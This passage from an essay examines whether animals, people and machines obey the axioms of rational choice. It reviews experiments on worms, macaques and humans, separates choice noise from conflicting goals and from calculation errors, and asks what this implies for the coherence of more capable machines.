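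Consistent choices can come from a very simple rule. Katzen and colleagues prove that, with two goods, a chooser satisfies GARP if it never spends a smaller share of its budget on a good when that good becomes relatively cheaper. In the example of a GARP violation with token prices of 1 and 2, the participant broke this rule by spending 20 of their 100 on X when it was cheap and 80 when it was expensive. The rule works because, with two goods, any direct contradiction requires spending a larger share on a good when it is relatively more expensive. Longer chains of contradictory choices always contain a direct contradiction, so the rule excludes those as well.

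A worm could follow this rule by bending its head a little further toward the side that smells better, without comparing combinations of food, remembering earlier choices or knowing that it had a budget. It is also unclear what the worms were maximizing. A worm that maximized food, or that maximized growth in the simplest way, would have fed almost entirely in the denser stream, but the worms regularly ate from both.

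### Why simpler minds might find the axioms easier

The psychologist Keith Stanovich argued in 2013 that people are sometimes less consistent than other animals because human minds are more complicated. Zilhão, in *Cognition and Rationality*, contrasts this with the usual explanation that people lack the computing power to work out the best choice. On Stanovich's view, more computing power would not remove the inconsistency. A simpler mind could find the axioms easier to obey for three reasons.

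One is contextual complexity. A pigeon that pecks for grain responds to a few features of its options, such as how much food there is and how hard it is to get. People also notice who is offering, what a choice will look like to others and what else they could have taken. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite guest passes up the last apple in a bowl but takes one when the bowl holds two. If the options are described as "an apple" and "nothing", the guest's preference reverses when the second apple is added. The contradiction disappears if "the last apple" counts as a different option from "an apple". The more context a chooser responds to, the more easily an experimenter's description of the options leaves out something that mattered.

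Stanovich's second reason is symbolic complexity, meaning that people value some acts for what they stand for. Someone might vote knowing that a single vote won't decide the election, or refuse to sell a wedding ring for ten times the price of an identical one. Expected utility theory weights the value of each outcome by its probability, but symbolic value may not scale with probability. If a guaranteed rescue stands for something that a 99 percent chance of rescue doesn't, a person's choices can violate the independence axiom without any error in reasoning.

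The third is conflict between desires and evaluations of those desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. These two attitudes rank smoking and not smoking in opposite orders, so the smoker's choices can change depending on which is stronger at the moment. An animal that has appetites but no opinions about them cannot have this conflict.

If this account is right, a machine's coherence depends less on how capable it is than on how much context, symbolism and self-evaluation go into its choices. A more capable machine could use more of all three, or it could calculate very well without using any of them.

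Some of the evidence that animals are more rational is weaker than it sounds. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a reward, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Zilhão describes a 2007 experiment by Jensen, Call and Tomasello in which chimpanzees almost always made selfish proposals and almost always accepted anything above zero. People often reject low offers as unfair, but someone who cares about fairness can do this and still satisfy every axiom, because the axioms don't specify what an agent should value. The experiment shows that chimpanzees come closer than people to maximizing their own payoff, not that they are more consistent.

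Harbaugh and colleagues describe other animal experiments, in which rats and pigeons pressed levers for food. The experimenters raised the price of one food and adjusted the animals' budgets so that they could still buy what they had been eating. After the change, 87 percent of the rats and 81 percent of the pigeons ate less of the food whose price had risen. This is sensible behavior, but Harbaugh and colleagues point out that the test is much less rigorous than the ones people take.

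### Does "rationality" mean the same thing in animals?

Zilhão argues that the comparison between species relies on three different meanings of "rationality", which the biologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished in 2006. Psychological rationality means having beliefs and desires that fit together. Economic rationality means choosing consistently, as the axioms require. Biological rationality means behaving in ways that spread one's genes. In Zilhão's reconstruction, Stanovich starts by claiming that biological rationality is found throughout nature, and that animals with simple minds in simple surroundings easily become economically rational as well. People do not, so he concludes that human complexity must break the connection between biological and economic rationality.

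According to Zilhão, the weak step is the assumption that biological success normally brings consistent choices. An animal that always maximized the spread of its genes would be consistent in the trivial sense of always maximizing something, but its choices between foods could still look contradictory. *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities* gives an example from Kacelnik, Schuck-Paim and Pompilio, in which animals sometimes choose a poorer source of food to check whether it has improved. This habit is sensible in a changing world, and it can produce apparently intransitive choices.

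A biologist can often make an animal's seemingly inconsistent choices consistent by redefining what the animal values, for instance by counting information as a reward. Zilhão warns that if researchers do this every time, the claim that animals are consistent becomes empty. Researchers could make most people's choices consistent in the same way. Zilhão concludes that "there simply is no human exceptionality" and that birds, rats and chimpanzees are no more rational than people.

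This objection undermines Stanovich's evolutionary starting point more than it undermines the three reasons. Whatever evolution favors, minds that respond to less context could still violate the axioms less often. To find out, researchers have to define rationality as obedience to stated axioms and use that same definition for several species.

*Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys* (Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues, 2023) did this for independence. Two macaques chose between gambles for up to half a milliliter of water, and 126 people chose between gambles for up to $20. In each test, one option was a certain medium reward and the other was a gamble that could yield nothing, the medium reward or a large one. The researchers then mixed the same chance of getting nothing into both options, which should not change an expected-utility maximizer's preference.

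Both monkeys violated the independence axiom to a statistically significant degree. When both options became less likely to yield a reward, they sometimes switched from the safer one to the riskier one, as people do in Allais's paradox, and sometimes the other way. Some people also violated the axiom, but the average across all the people showed no significant violation. The experiment doesn't support the idea that simpler primates follow the axiom more closely. It also doesn't establish that people are more consistent than macaques. There were only two monkeys, and each was analyzed individually, whereas opposite errors by different people could cancel out in the average.

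The errors also differed between the species. A model that Seak and colleagues fitted to the human choices predicted the monkeys' choices well (correlations of 0.81 and 0.83), but a model fitted to the human violations of independence did not predict the monkeys' behavior (correlation of 0.08). In *Risky choice*, Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022) attribute monkeys' violations to probability weighting, which means treating some chances as larger or smaller than they are. Economists have long explained human violations the same way. Evidently, a monkey with only a few things to care about can still depart systematically from expected utility.

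*C. elegans*, the worm that satisfied GARP with food, can violate transitivity with smells. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) placed 100 to 200 worms in a dish and let them crawl toward either of two substances. They used various doses of seven substances, plus a neutral option, which made 28 options and 378 pairs. In more than 85 percent of pairs, the worms preferred whichever option attracted them more on its own, so most of the results fitted a ranking. But one set of three odors produced a reliable cycle, in which the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole.

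A group's choices can form a cycle even if each member is consistent, as sometimes happens when voters rank three candidates differently. Iwanir and colleagues ruled this out by retesting the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. Most of them chose diacetyl the second time. The cycle seems to result from how the smells interact. A moderate background of diacetyl turned the worms' attraction to trimethylthiazole into repulsion, while a background of trimethylthiazole left their attraction to diacetyl unchanged. So even in an animal that has no symbols and doesn't reflect on its desires, the attractiveness of one option depended on what else was present.

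Full cycles were nevertheless rare. Among the 243 sets of three different substances that Iwanir and colleagues could classify with confidence, only 3 percent formed one, compared with the quarter that coin flips would produce. The worms also violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that a choice between two options should not depend on whether a third is available. (This is the condition that Sen's polite guest breaks, and it is separate from the independence axiom for gambles.)

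The same condition gives mixed results in other simple organisms. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* describes a slime mold, which has no brain, whose preference between foods changes when another food is added. Colonies of house-hunting ants, however, satisfy the condition in some situations. These experiments record actual choices, unlike the survey in which people rank animals, humans and machines by how coherent they seem. In the experiments, coherence neither consistently rises nor consistently falls with the complexity of the organism.

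That is a problem for the third premise, even if the link within the human species is real and causal. A trend within one kind of thing often fails between kinds. For example, larger species of mammal tend to live longer than smaller ones, but among dogs the larger breeds die younger. Similarly, abler people can be more consistent than less able people, while the consistency of a worm, a monkey or a machine depends on how each is built. Extending the human trend to machines requires a reason to think that machines are inconsistent for the same reasons as people. If people contradict themselves only because they aren't able enough to avoid it, more ability might make machines more consistent too.

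## Is human inconsistency noise or conflict between drives?

People contradict themselves partly because of noise, which is random variation in choice around a stable preference. They also do so because of goal conflict, in which two or more stable aims pull their choices in different directions and never combine into one ranking. Ability could well reduce noise, for instance if more able people compare options more precisely. But the same gain in precision can make an agent with conflicting goals contradict itself more often.

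### One improvement, two opposite effects

Take an agent that values three options, A, B and C, at 2, 1 and 0, but compares them imperfectly. It chooses by the logistic rule, a common model of noisy choice:

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(value of X − value of Y)))

The number λ is the agent's precision. At a precision of 0 the agent flips a coin, and at a very high precision it almost always takes the better option. At a precision of 1, it takes A over B 73.1 percent of the time, B over C equally often, and A over C 88.1 percent of the time. A cycle can run in either direction, so the chance of one is

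0.731 × 0.731 × 0.119 + 0.269 × 0.269 × 0.881 ≈ 0.127

At a precision of 3, the chance falls to 0.0045.

Suppose a divided agent has three drives, which rank three options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three drives prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preference is therefore cyclic, as it can be in an election, even though each drive's ranking is consistent. Suppose also that the agent follows the majority with the probability that the logistic rule gives for a value difference of 1. At a precision of 1, this probability is 73.1 percent, and the chance of a cycle is 0.731³ + 0.269³, or about 0.41. At a precision of 3, the agent follows the majority 95 percent of the time, and the chance of a cycle rises to about 0.86.

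| Precision | Noisy agent: triples with a cycle | Divided agent: triples with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 12.7% | 41% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 69% |
| 3 | 0.45% | 86% |
| Approaching infinity | 0% | 100% |

Greater precision removes the noisy agent's contradictions, because they come from failing to follow its ranking. The divided agent contradicts itself by following its drives, so precision exposes contradictions that noise was hiding. If people are mostly like the noisy agent, a correlation between ability and consistency shows that ability reduces noise, but not what more ability would do to a divided agent.

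### How experiments separate the two

A single cycle could come from either agent, so researchers offer people the same choices repeatedly. At a precision of 1, the two agents above both take A over B and B over C 73 percent of the time. On the third pair, the noisy agent usually takes A over C, while the divided agent usually takes C over A. The divided agent's usual choices therefore form a cycle, which researchers call a violation of weak stochastic transitivity. If a person's usual choices also form a cycle, symmetrical noise around one ranking is a poor explanation.

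The test can still mislead. With few repetitions, a person's usual choice may be the wrong one by chance. The person's ranking may also change from moment to moment. Suppose each of the three drives controls a random third of the choices. The agent then has an ordinary ranking at every moment, yet over many repetitions it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, describe a stricter test that Regenwetter and colleagues proposed for this case. However often an agent switches between orderly rankings, its choices must satisfy

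P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

An agent whose drives take turns barely passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the maximum allowed. The divided agent, whose drives vote on every choice, fails with 0.73 + 0.73 − 0.27 = 1.19. Some researchers reply that a mixture of rankings with added errors could also fail. The dispute has remained unsettled since the psychologist Amos Tversky reported stable preference cycles in 1969.

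Response times offer a way around this problem. People usually take longer and make more errors when a decision is close. If noise caused a cycle, at least one of the choices in it should be slow. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues checked this in two existing experiments with repeated choices between lotteries. They called a choice fast if a participant's average time for it was below that participant's median.

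In one experiment, the average participant's usual choices formed a cycle in about 20 of 95 possible cases, and in 54 percent of these cycles every choice was fast. In the other experiment, the figures were about 47 of 306 cases and 90 percent. The economists then applied a more formal method, which works whatever shape the noise takes, and still found a substantial number of stable cycles. The method assumes that closer decisions take longer, which is one of the best-supported findings in psychology.

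A statistical model can also separate noise from preference. The researcher assumes that each person has a stable utility function plus some random error, and estimates both from many choices. This approach works with ordinary price lists, and most of the evidence about ability comes from it.

### What ability seems to reduce

Random choices can look cautious on one price list and bold on another. In *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues used this to test whether ability changes people's taste for risk or only their errors. Their data come from the same Danish online experiment that produced the adult correlation of 0.12 between matrices scores and consistency, so their results help explain that correlation but are not independent evidence that it exists.

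Each of their two lists had ten rows, and each row offered a safer gamble and a riskier one. If someone truly prefers the safer gamble in k rows but has a chance e of picking at random in each row, they will choose it in k + e(5 − k) rows on average, so errors pull the total toward five. A person who cares only about average winnings prefers the safer gamble in two rows of the first list and five rows of the second. A moderately cautious person prefers it in more than five rows of the second list.

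People with higher matrices scores made fewer safe choices on the first list and more on the second, as we would expect if they simply make fewer errors. Among 905 people who completed both lists, the correlations were −0.12 and 0.08. Both are small, but a real link between ability and taste for risk shouldn't change direction when the prizes change.

The economists then fitted a model in which both risk aversion and noise could vary with ability. Ability had no significant relation to risk aversion, but abler people's choices were clearly less noisy. The model also controlled for schooling and personality, so differences in education probably don't explain the whole link between ability and consistency.

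The estimated noise parameter averaged about 0.23 and was 0.009 lower for each additional puzzle a person solved. One standard deviation is about three puzzles, so people who scored one standard deviation higher had roughly 12 percent less noise, or 14 percent more precision. If the noisy agent's precision rises by that much, from 1 to 1.14, its rate of cycles falls from 12.7 to 10.7 percent, whereas the divided agent's rate rises from 41 to 45 percent.

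The model behind Andersson and colleagues' results allows each person only one utility function, so it counts any choice that doesn't fit that function as noise. A person with two conflicting attitudes to risk would look noisy, and so would someone who habitually switches near the middle of any list. The results are therefore strong evidence that ability doesn't change people's taste for risk, but weaker evidence that the noise it reduces is purely random.

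In *Cognitive abilities and risk-taking*, Amador, Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2021) gave 556 first-year business and economics students in Spain two price lists, one with only gains and one that also had losses. About 18 percent of the students were inconsistent on the first list and 14 percent on the second. A combined score on several ability tests that was one standard deviation higher went with an inconsistency rate 7 percentage points lower on the first list and 8 points lower on the second. Ability was not significantly related to how many cautious choices the students made.

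The inconsistent students did not choose randomly throughout. On the list of gains, the chance of the larger prize rose from 10 percent in the first row to 100 percent in the last. In the first three rows, at least 85 percent of the inconsistent students took the safer gamble, as nearly all the consistent students did. In most of the middle rows, where the two prizes had similar chances, they split about evenly. Amador and colleagues conclude that people start to guess when the probabilities become hard to work with. But each student saw each row only once, so an even split could also come from students with different stable habits.

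They also tried to separate miscalculation from inattention. In the last row, students chose between a certain €40 and a certain €77, which requires no calculation. Ability had no significant relation to choosing the €40, although it predicted switching back and forth on the rest of the list. This suggests that abler students miscalculate less but pay no more attention. However, only 31 students chose the €40, too few to rule out a modest effect. A longer version of the Cognitive Reflection Test predicted consistency, but speed at adding four-digit numbers didn't, so if abler students are more consistent because they calculate better, the relevant skill is apparently not arithmetic.

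Mechera‑Ostrovsky and colleagues' meta-analysis of ability and risk aversion pooled 62 correlations from 18,422 people. The overall correlation was −0.03 (95 percent interval −0.08 to 0.02). When they sorted the correlations by type of task, the average was −0.10 on tasks where random choices look cautious and 0.01 on tasks where they look bold. If errors were the only influence, the second figure should be clearly positive, so these averages fit the error explanation less well than Andersson and colleagues' experiment does. But the studies also differed in their participants and ability tests, whereas Andersson and colleagues gave both lists to the same people.

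### What happens in the brain during an inconsistent choice

If inconsistency comes from noise, the noise must arise somewhere between seeing the options and pressing a button. Kurtz-David and colleagues looked for this noise in brain scans of 33 participants. The Afriat index gives one score to a whole series of choices, so they needed a new measure for individual choices. They calculated the inconsistency of each participant's series, removed one choice, and recalculated it. The difference shows how much that choice contributed to the inconsistency.

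Several regions at the front and back of the brain's midline were more active when a choice was more inconsistent. Their activity also rose with the value of the chosen bundle. In 24 of the 33 participants, activity in at least one region tracked both inconsistency and value. Activity in the primary visual cortex, which the researchers used as a comparison, did not track inconsistency.

Brain regions involved in judging value are more active when people make worse choices. Kurtz-David and colleagues explain this with a model in which the brain adds a random amount to the value of each option and picks the option with the highest total. An inferior option can win only if its random amount is large enough to make up for its lower value, so the total signal is unusually high when people make a bad choice.

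The researchers also tested whether inconsistent choices came from imprecise cursor movements or misread numbers. In one extra task, participants moved a cursor to a marked point on a line, and in the other they moved it to a point given by its coordinates. People who were less accurate on these tasks were not significantly more inconsistent in their choices, so these errors probably weren't the main cause. With so few participants, however, the study could have missed a moderate link.

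The scans fit the view that people's valuations fluctuate, but they don't show why. Kurtz-David and colleagues say the fluctuations could come from random activity in neurons or from changes in attention or strategy. Alternating drives could also cause them. The results are therefore stronger evidence for noise over clumsiness than for noise over goal conflict.

### Inconsistency that precision would not remove

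Some contradictions are too regular to be noise. A person who sets a 6 a.m. alarm every night, then turns it off and goes back to sleep every morning, predictably makes two conflicting choices. Some smokers who want to quit sign contracts that fine them if they smoke again. A fine can't prevent a random slip, so signing makes sense only if the smoker expects a temptation that the fine could outweigh. Judging the options more precisely might not help either person, because they may already know exactly how good the cigarette or the extra sleep will be.

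The stable cycles that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found are another example. The most common ones involved a series of small trades. Participants repeatedly gave up a little prize money for a slightly better chance of winning, but when they chose between the first and last options in the series, they took the larger prize over the better chance. They may have wanted both a good chance and a large prize and never settled how to trade one off against the other. Or they may have used a shortcut, such as ignoring small differences in prize money. Stable cycles show that a person has no single ranking of the options, but they don't by themselves show that the person has conflicting goals.

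The economist Kenneth May made a similar case long before anyone used response times. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), he argued from experiments that in many economic situations no utility function even approximately represents people's preferences.

Violations of independence can be stable too. One is the common ratio effect, in which people switch to the riskier option once both options become less likely to pay. Some economists have suggested that noise could explain it. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues tested this explanation in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, using a method that separates noise from preference, and found that noise can't account for the effect. Someone with this preference who chose without any noise would switch every time, so they would be more predictable but still not maximize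 expected utility.

### Conflicting values can still produce consistent choices

Conflict between drives does not always lead to contradictions. The divided agent has cyclic preferences because it chooses between two options by picking the one that most of its drives rank higher. Suppose instead that an option gets 2 points for each drive that ranks it first, 1 for each that ranks it second and 0 for each that ranks it last, with the three drives weighted at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A scores 1.2, B scores 1.1 and C scores 0.7. The drives disagree as much as before, but the agent now has a single ranking, and greater precision makes its choices more consistent.

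People may do something like this when their moral values conflict. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) asked 1,745 people how a country should end a war it was certain to win. Bombing civilians would save soldiers on both sides by making the enemy surrender sooner. In one scenario, the options were to kill no civilians and let 6 million soldiers die, kill 1 million and let 4 million die, kill 2 million and let 2 million die, or kill 3 million and let none die. Each person judged 21 scenarios with different numbers, then judged them all again after a change in who had supported the war or volunteered to fight.

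The experiment tested a theory about moral dilemmas from the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Joshua Greene. In their theory, people feel an emotional alarm at killing the innocent, while deliberate reasoning leads them to favor saving the most lives. They feel the alarm as an absolute prohibition that they can't weigh against anything else, so they should always choose one extreme or the other. But 71 percent of participants chose a compromise at least some of the time.

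The compromises were also consistent. When both soldiers and civilians were unwilling participants in the war, 71 percent of people satisfied GARP across all 21 scenarios. Some did so automatically by giving the same extreme answer every time, but 59 percent of those who compromised satisfied it too. Simulated participants who answered at random committed a median of 61 violations. When Guzmán and colleagues simulated perfectly consistent participants who each made one random slip, only 39 percent satisfied GARP.

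People weighed lives differently depending on the circumstances. In a model of the average answers, civilians' lives had a weight of 0.61 and soldiers' lives 0.39 when neither group was willing. The weight on civilians rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. These shifts are consistent if the death of a volunteer counts as a different outcome from the death of a conscript.

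The study is a good counterexample to the idea that conflicting values must produce incoherence, but it is a fairly easy case. The choices were hypothetical, with at most seven options in each scenario. Participants also had only two things to trade off, and a voting cycle like the divided agent's needs at least three drives. Simple rules can also satisfy GARP when there are only two goods, so the results don't prove that people weighed the lives as Guzmán and colleagues propose. And because the scenarios involved no gambles, the results don't show whether participants maximized expected utility.

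### What this means for the human correlation

Most people are probably inconsistent because of both noise and conflict between drives. A hypothetical person might have a clear but noisy ranking for 90 percent of triples and be divided, like the agent with three drives, about the other 10 percent. As precision rises from 1 to 3, the share of all triples in which this person's choices form a cycle falls from 15.6 to 9.0 percent. Cycles from conflict more than double over the same range, from 4.1 to 8.6 percent, but a researcher who measured only the total would conclude that precision makes people more coherent. If precision kept rising, the total would then rise slightly, to 10 percent.

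The human correlation could therefore be real and causal without showing whether ability resolves conflicts between goals. To find out, researchers would have to test whether more able people have fewer stable cycles, or whether they are better at combining several aims into one ranking. The studies of ability and price lists don't answer either question, because their tasks mostly detect random errors and their models treat any conflict as noise. If ability mainly reduces noise, the correlation gives some reason to expect a more capable machine to be more consistent when its inconsistency is also noise, but very little reason when training has left it with conflicting aims. Researchers can check whether a machine's inconsistency is noise by testing it repeatedly.

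## Do the tests measure coherent goals or correct calculation?

People can violate the axioms because they miscalculate what an option offers, even when their aims don't conflict. The inference from people to machines assumes that the tests measure how coherent goals are. If the tests mostly detect miscalculation, a high score mainly shows correct calculation.

Suppose Carla can choose between three tickets, each with a prize of €100. The first wins if two coin tosses both land heads, the second has a 30% chance of winning, and the third has a 25% chance. Carla prefers the coin ticket to the 30% ticket, because two even chances sound like good odds, and she prefers the 30% ticket to the 25% one. But two heads come up a quarter of the time, so the coin ticket is equivalent to the 25% ticket, and she has ranked a 25% chance of €100 both above and below a 30% chance. When a friend shows her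 that ½ × ½ = ¼, she switches to the 30% ticket and the contradiction disappears.

Dan wants to save for a deposit on a flat, but he also wants to go out in the evenings. Every payday he moves €200 into a savings account, and around the 20th he pays a €5 fee to withdraw it and spends it. He knows that the fees cost him €60 a year and that he could avoid them by never moving the money. His arithmetic is already correct, so showing it to him changes nothing, and he reverses his plan again the next month.

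Carla has made a calculation error, which is a mistake in working out what an option offers or how well it serves a given aim. Some calculation errors are random slips, but Carla's is systematic. She makes it every time and without hesitation, so a researcher who repeated or timed her choices would correctly conclude that they weren't noise. But the researcher would be wrong to conclude that her goals conflict, because her only goal is to win €100.

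The economists Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, describe decisions in a way that makes the difference precise. Slightly simplified, the best choice is the option x that solves

max u(F(x)), over all x in X

Here X is the set of available options, F(x) gives the probability of each consequence of choosing x, and u scores those prospects by how much the person wants them. Carla makes a calculation error because she has the wrong F for the coin ticket. Someone else might have the right F and still overlook the best option in a long list, which is also a calculation error. Dan gets F right, but he uses one u on payday and a different one on the 20th.

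### Riskless payments that look like gambles

When someone makes an odd choice between gambles, it's hard to tell whether they miscalculated or have an unusual taste for risk. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) addressed this by removing the risk and keeping the complicated description. Participants saw a set of 100 boxes in which, for example, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box opened at random. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a mirror, they would receive the average of all 100 boxes, or $22.50 for certain. A cautious person can reasonably value the lottery at less than $22.50, but anyone who wants money should value the mirror at exactly $22.50, so a wrong valuation of the mirror can't be due to a taste for risk.

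In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online used price lists to value 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors. With the lotteries, they showed two patterns that economists usually explain with prospect theory. In the fourfold pattern, usually attributed to probability weighting, people seek risk when a gain is unlikely and avoid it when a gain is likely, and do the opposite with losses. The other pattern is loss aversion, and participants gave losses roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much weight as gains.

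The fourfold pattern was 97 percent as strong with the mirrors as with the lotteries, and loss aversion was 80 percent as strong. People whose valuations of lotteries were far from the average payout also tended to be far off on mirrors (a correlation of 0.68). Those who did badly on the Cognitive Reflection Test showed the patterns more strongly with both lotteries and mirrors. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like a preference about risk is a systematic mistake people make when something is complicated to value.

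Difficult arithmetic doesn't seem to be the cause. Oprea ran a version with four boxes instead of 100, and the results hardly changed. He suspects many people avoid the effort of setting up the problem and settle for a rough estimate. In another version, with university students and stakes five times as high, the fourfold pattern was weaker for both lotteries and mirrors, as we'd expect if people take more care when they can earn more.

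Other researchers think many participants didn't understand the mirrors. Uri Simonsohn reanalyzed Oprea's experiments with Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu, and summarizes the results on the research blog Data Colada. Across all the experiments, 75% of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among those who answered every question correctly, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. About 21% of all participants gave valuations that made no sense, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

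Careless answers can look like caution or boldness on other price lists, and Simonsohn points out that they can also look like the fourfold pattern. People who pick a row at random on a list from $0 to $25 will answer $12.50 on average, which is $10 too much for a mirror worth $2.50 and $10 too little for one worth $22.50. They will seem to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, although they haven't thought about probabilities.

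Oprea replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025) that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, who made far fewer mistakes as they went through them. He also showed that the patterns survive among participants who made no mistakes on these questions if we look at the mean instead of the median. About three-quarters of these participants' errors on mirrors went in the direction that prospect theory predicts, and these errors still predicted their valuations of lotteries.

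I don't think this rules out careless answers. If guesses were spread evenly over the price list, about 80 percent would err in the predicted direction on the fourfold-pattern tasks. People who guess on mirrors probably also guess on lotteries, so their errors on the two would be correlated.

The newest evidence, from more than 4,000 people, mostly goes against Oprea's interpretation. Bernheim and colleagues compared risky and riskless tasks that tested for caution about small stakes and for the common ratio effect, a violation of independence. When they emphasized that the riskless tasks involved no risk, or counted only the tasks people had understood, both patterns remained strong in the risky tasks but became much weaker in the riskless ones. Confusion about the riskless tasks therefore probably explains much of the similarity Oprea found.

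However, Bernheim and colleagues also found that tests of understanding did not detect a substantial share of the plainly inferior choices in the riskless tasks. Some people understood the options and still failed to pick the best one. Calculation errors are therefore common even when people want only one thing, but it is unclear how many violations of expected utility these errors explain.

### Do people want to correct their violations?

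Another way to identify calculation errors is to show people their violations and let them reconsider. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage reversed one of his own choices after seeing that it broke the independence axiom, and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people see their violations in the same way. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first saw six axioms, including transitivity, independence and dominance, illustrated with colored circles that stood for lotteries. For each axiom, they could either have it applied to a choice for them or make the choice themselves. About 85 percent chose to have the axiom applied. They were also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should take C over A. Only about 10 percent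 accepted these, so most participants weren't just agreeing to everything.

Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries that earlier researchers had used to provoke violations of the axioms. People who had endorsed an axiom were no more likely to follow it. They broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who hadn't endorsed it, a difference that could be due to chance.

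Finally, participants saw each conflict on one screen, with the axiom they had endorsed, the choices that broke it and an explanation of why the choices didn't fit the axiom. They could change the choices, drop the axiom, do both or leave everything as it was. In 47 percent of cases they changed their choices to fit the axiom, and in 13 percent they dropped the axiom and kept their choices. In 37 percent they left the conflict in place.

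The people who changed their choices look like Carla. Those who left the conflict in place could be like Dan, with two commitments that they can't combine. Or they may not have followed the explanation, may have thought the axiom was right in general but wrong in this case, or may have thought that a few dollars weren't worth more effort.

Even the 47 percent is less clear than it looks. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalyzed the data one axiom at a time and compared each axiom with its opposite. If people revise their choices because they find an axiom convincing, they should revise less often to fit its opposite. They clearly did so only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives (the condition that Sen's polite guest breaks). There was no reliable difference for the other four axioms, including independence and dominance, but few participants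 had endorsed the opposite rules, so these comparisons could easily have missed one.

In a larger online experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck, though, participants changed their choices to fit the independence axiom in 31 percent of conflicts and to fit its opposite equally often. At least some of these revisions must come from a wish to agree with whatever rule they were shown.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people don't recognize violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out. If so, some of the conflicts that people left in place are also due to calculation errors. But Bayle and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Humphrey and Kruse, in which people kept violating independence after reading Savage's argument for it. The evidence that violations are mistakes people want to fix is therefore strongest for transitivity. It is much weaker for independence,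 the axiom that distinguishes expected-utility maximization from merely having a ranking.

### From the laboratory to the supermarket

If a test of choice consistency measured how well someone's goals fit together, people who did well on it should also be consistent elsewhere. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices that 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain made in an experiment with what the same people had bought. In the experiment, they divided tokens between two accounts 22 times, as in other budget tasks. For the purchases, the economists added up two years of meat and vegetables by month and treated each month as a budget choice, which gave 24 choices at changing prices.

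The average Afriat index was almost the same in both settings, 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. But the correlation between customers' scores in the two settings was −0.011, effectively zero. Three other measures of consistency gave similar results.

To test whether the kind of choice or the setting was responsible, Chen and colleagues gave 302 other customers three tasks with almost the same layout. Participants divided tokens between two risky accounts, money between themselves and a stranger, and a food budget between ham and tomatoes. Scores correlated at 0.41 between the risky and sharing tasks, 0.31 between the risky and food tasks, and 0.25 between the sharing and food tasks. Scores on risky choices were therefore more closely related to scores on a food task in the same laboratory setting than they had been to scores from real food shopping.

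Supermarket scores correlated weakly with one another. Correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.17 between pairs of foods and from 0.11 to 0.19 between pairs of years. Correlations were moderate on some other measures, for instance when the economists assumed a more specific form of preference.

Such unstable scores could hide a real link. If we treat the average correlation between years, about 0.15, as the reliability of the supermarket score, and use the figure of 0.511 that Nitsch and colleagues found for a laboratory task, then even a perfect link between the underlying traits would produce a correlation of only

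√(0.511 × 0.15) ≈ 0.28

With 1,055 people, however, the data are hard to reconcile with an observed correlation above about 0.05. Dividing by 0.28 to correct for measurement error gives a correlation of at most about 0.18 between the traits themselves. This estimate is rough because the reliability figures come from other people and partly from another task, but it suggests that measurement error alone doesn't explain the result.

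Inconsistent supermarket purchases also don't necessarily mean that a shopper's goals are incoherent. Customers bought different mixes of food in spring than in fall and winter, and a household may buy more meat one month because guests are coming. Changes like these could make someone who knows exactly what they want appear inconsistent. Even so, it's hard to see the laboratory score as a measure of how well a person's goals fit together in general. People may behave similarly across the laboratory tasks partly because they handle the screen in the same way. Of those who usually chose near the middle in the risky task when prices were similar, 45 percent did the same in the sharing task, compared with 20 percent of the others.

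Ability also had a limited role. In the first experiment, people who solved more of the seven Raven's puzzles were better at avoiding dominated options, but they didn't score significantly higher on the Afriat index, either in the experiment or in the supermarket. People who shopped at the supermarket more often were more consistent there. Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be a set of skills rather than a single ability.

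### What more ability would change

Greater ability should reduce calculation errors in any agent, human or machine, because calculating correctly is a large part of what ability means. In the formula, a more able agent has a more accurate F and is better at finding the best x. The function u is an input to the calculation, so an agent with two conflicting versions of u can calculate flawlessly with each.

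Suppose Dan becomes much better with money. He finds an account with higher interest and no withdrawal fee, so saving and spending both become easier. He still moves €200 into the account on payday and takes it out on the 20th. A test that measures inconsistency by how much money a person loses through it would now give him a perfect score, although his two aims conflict as much as before.

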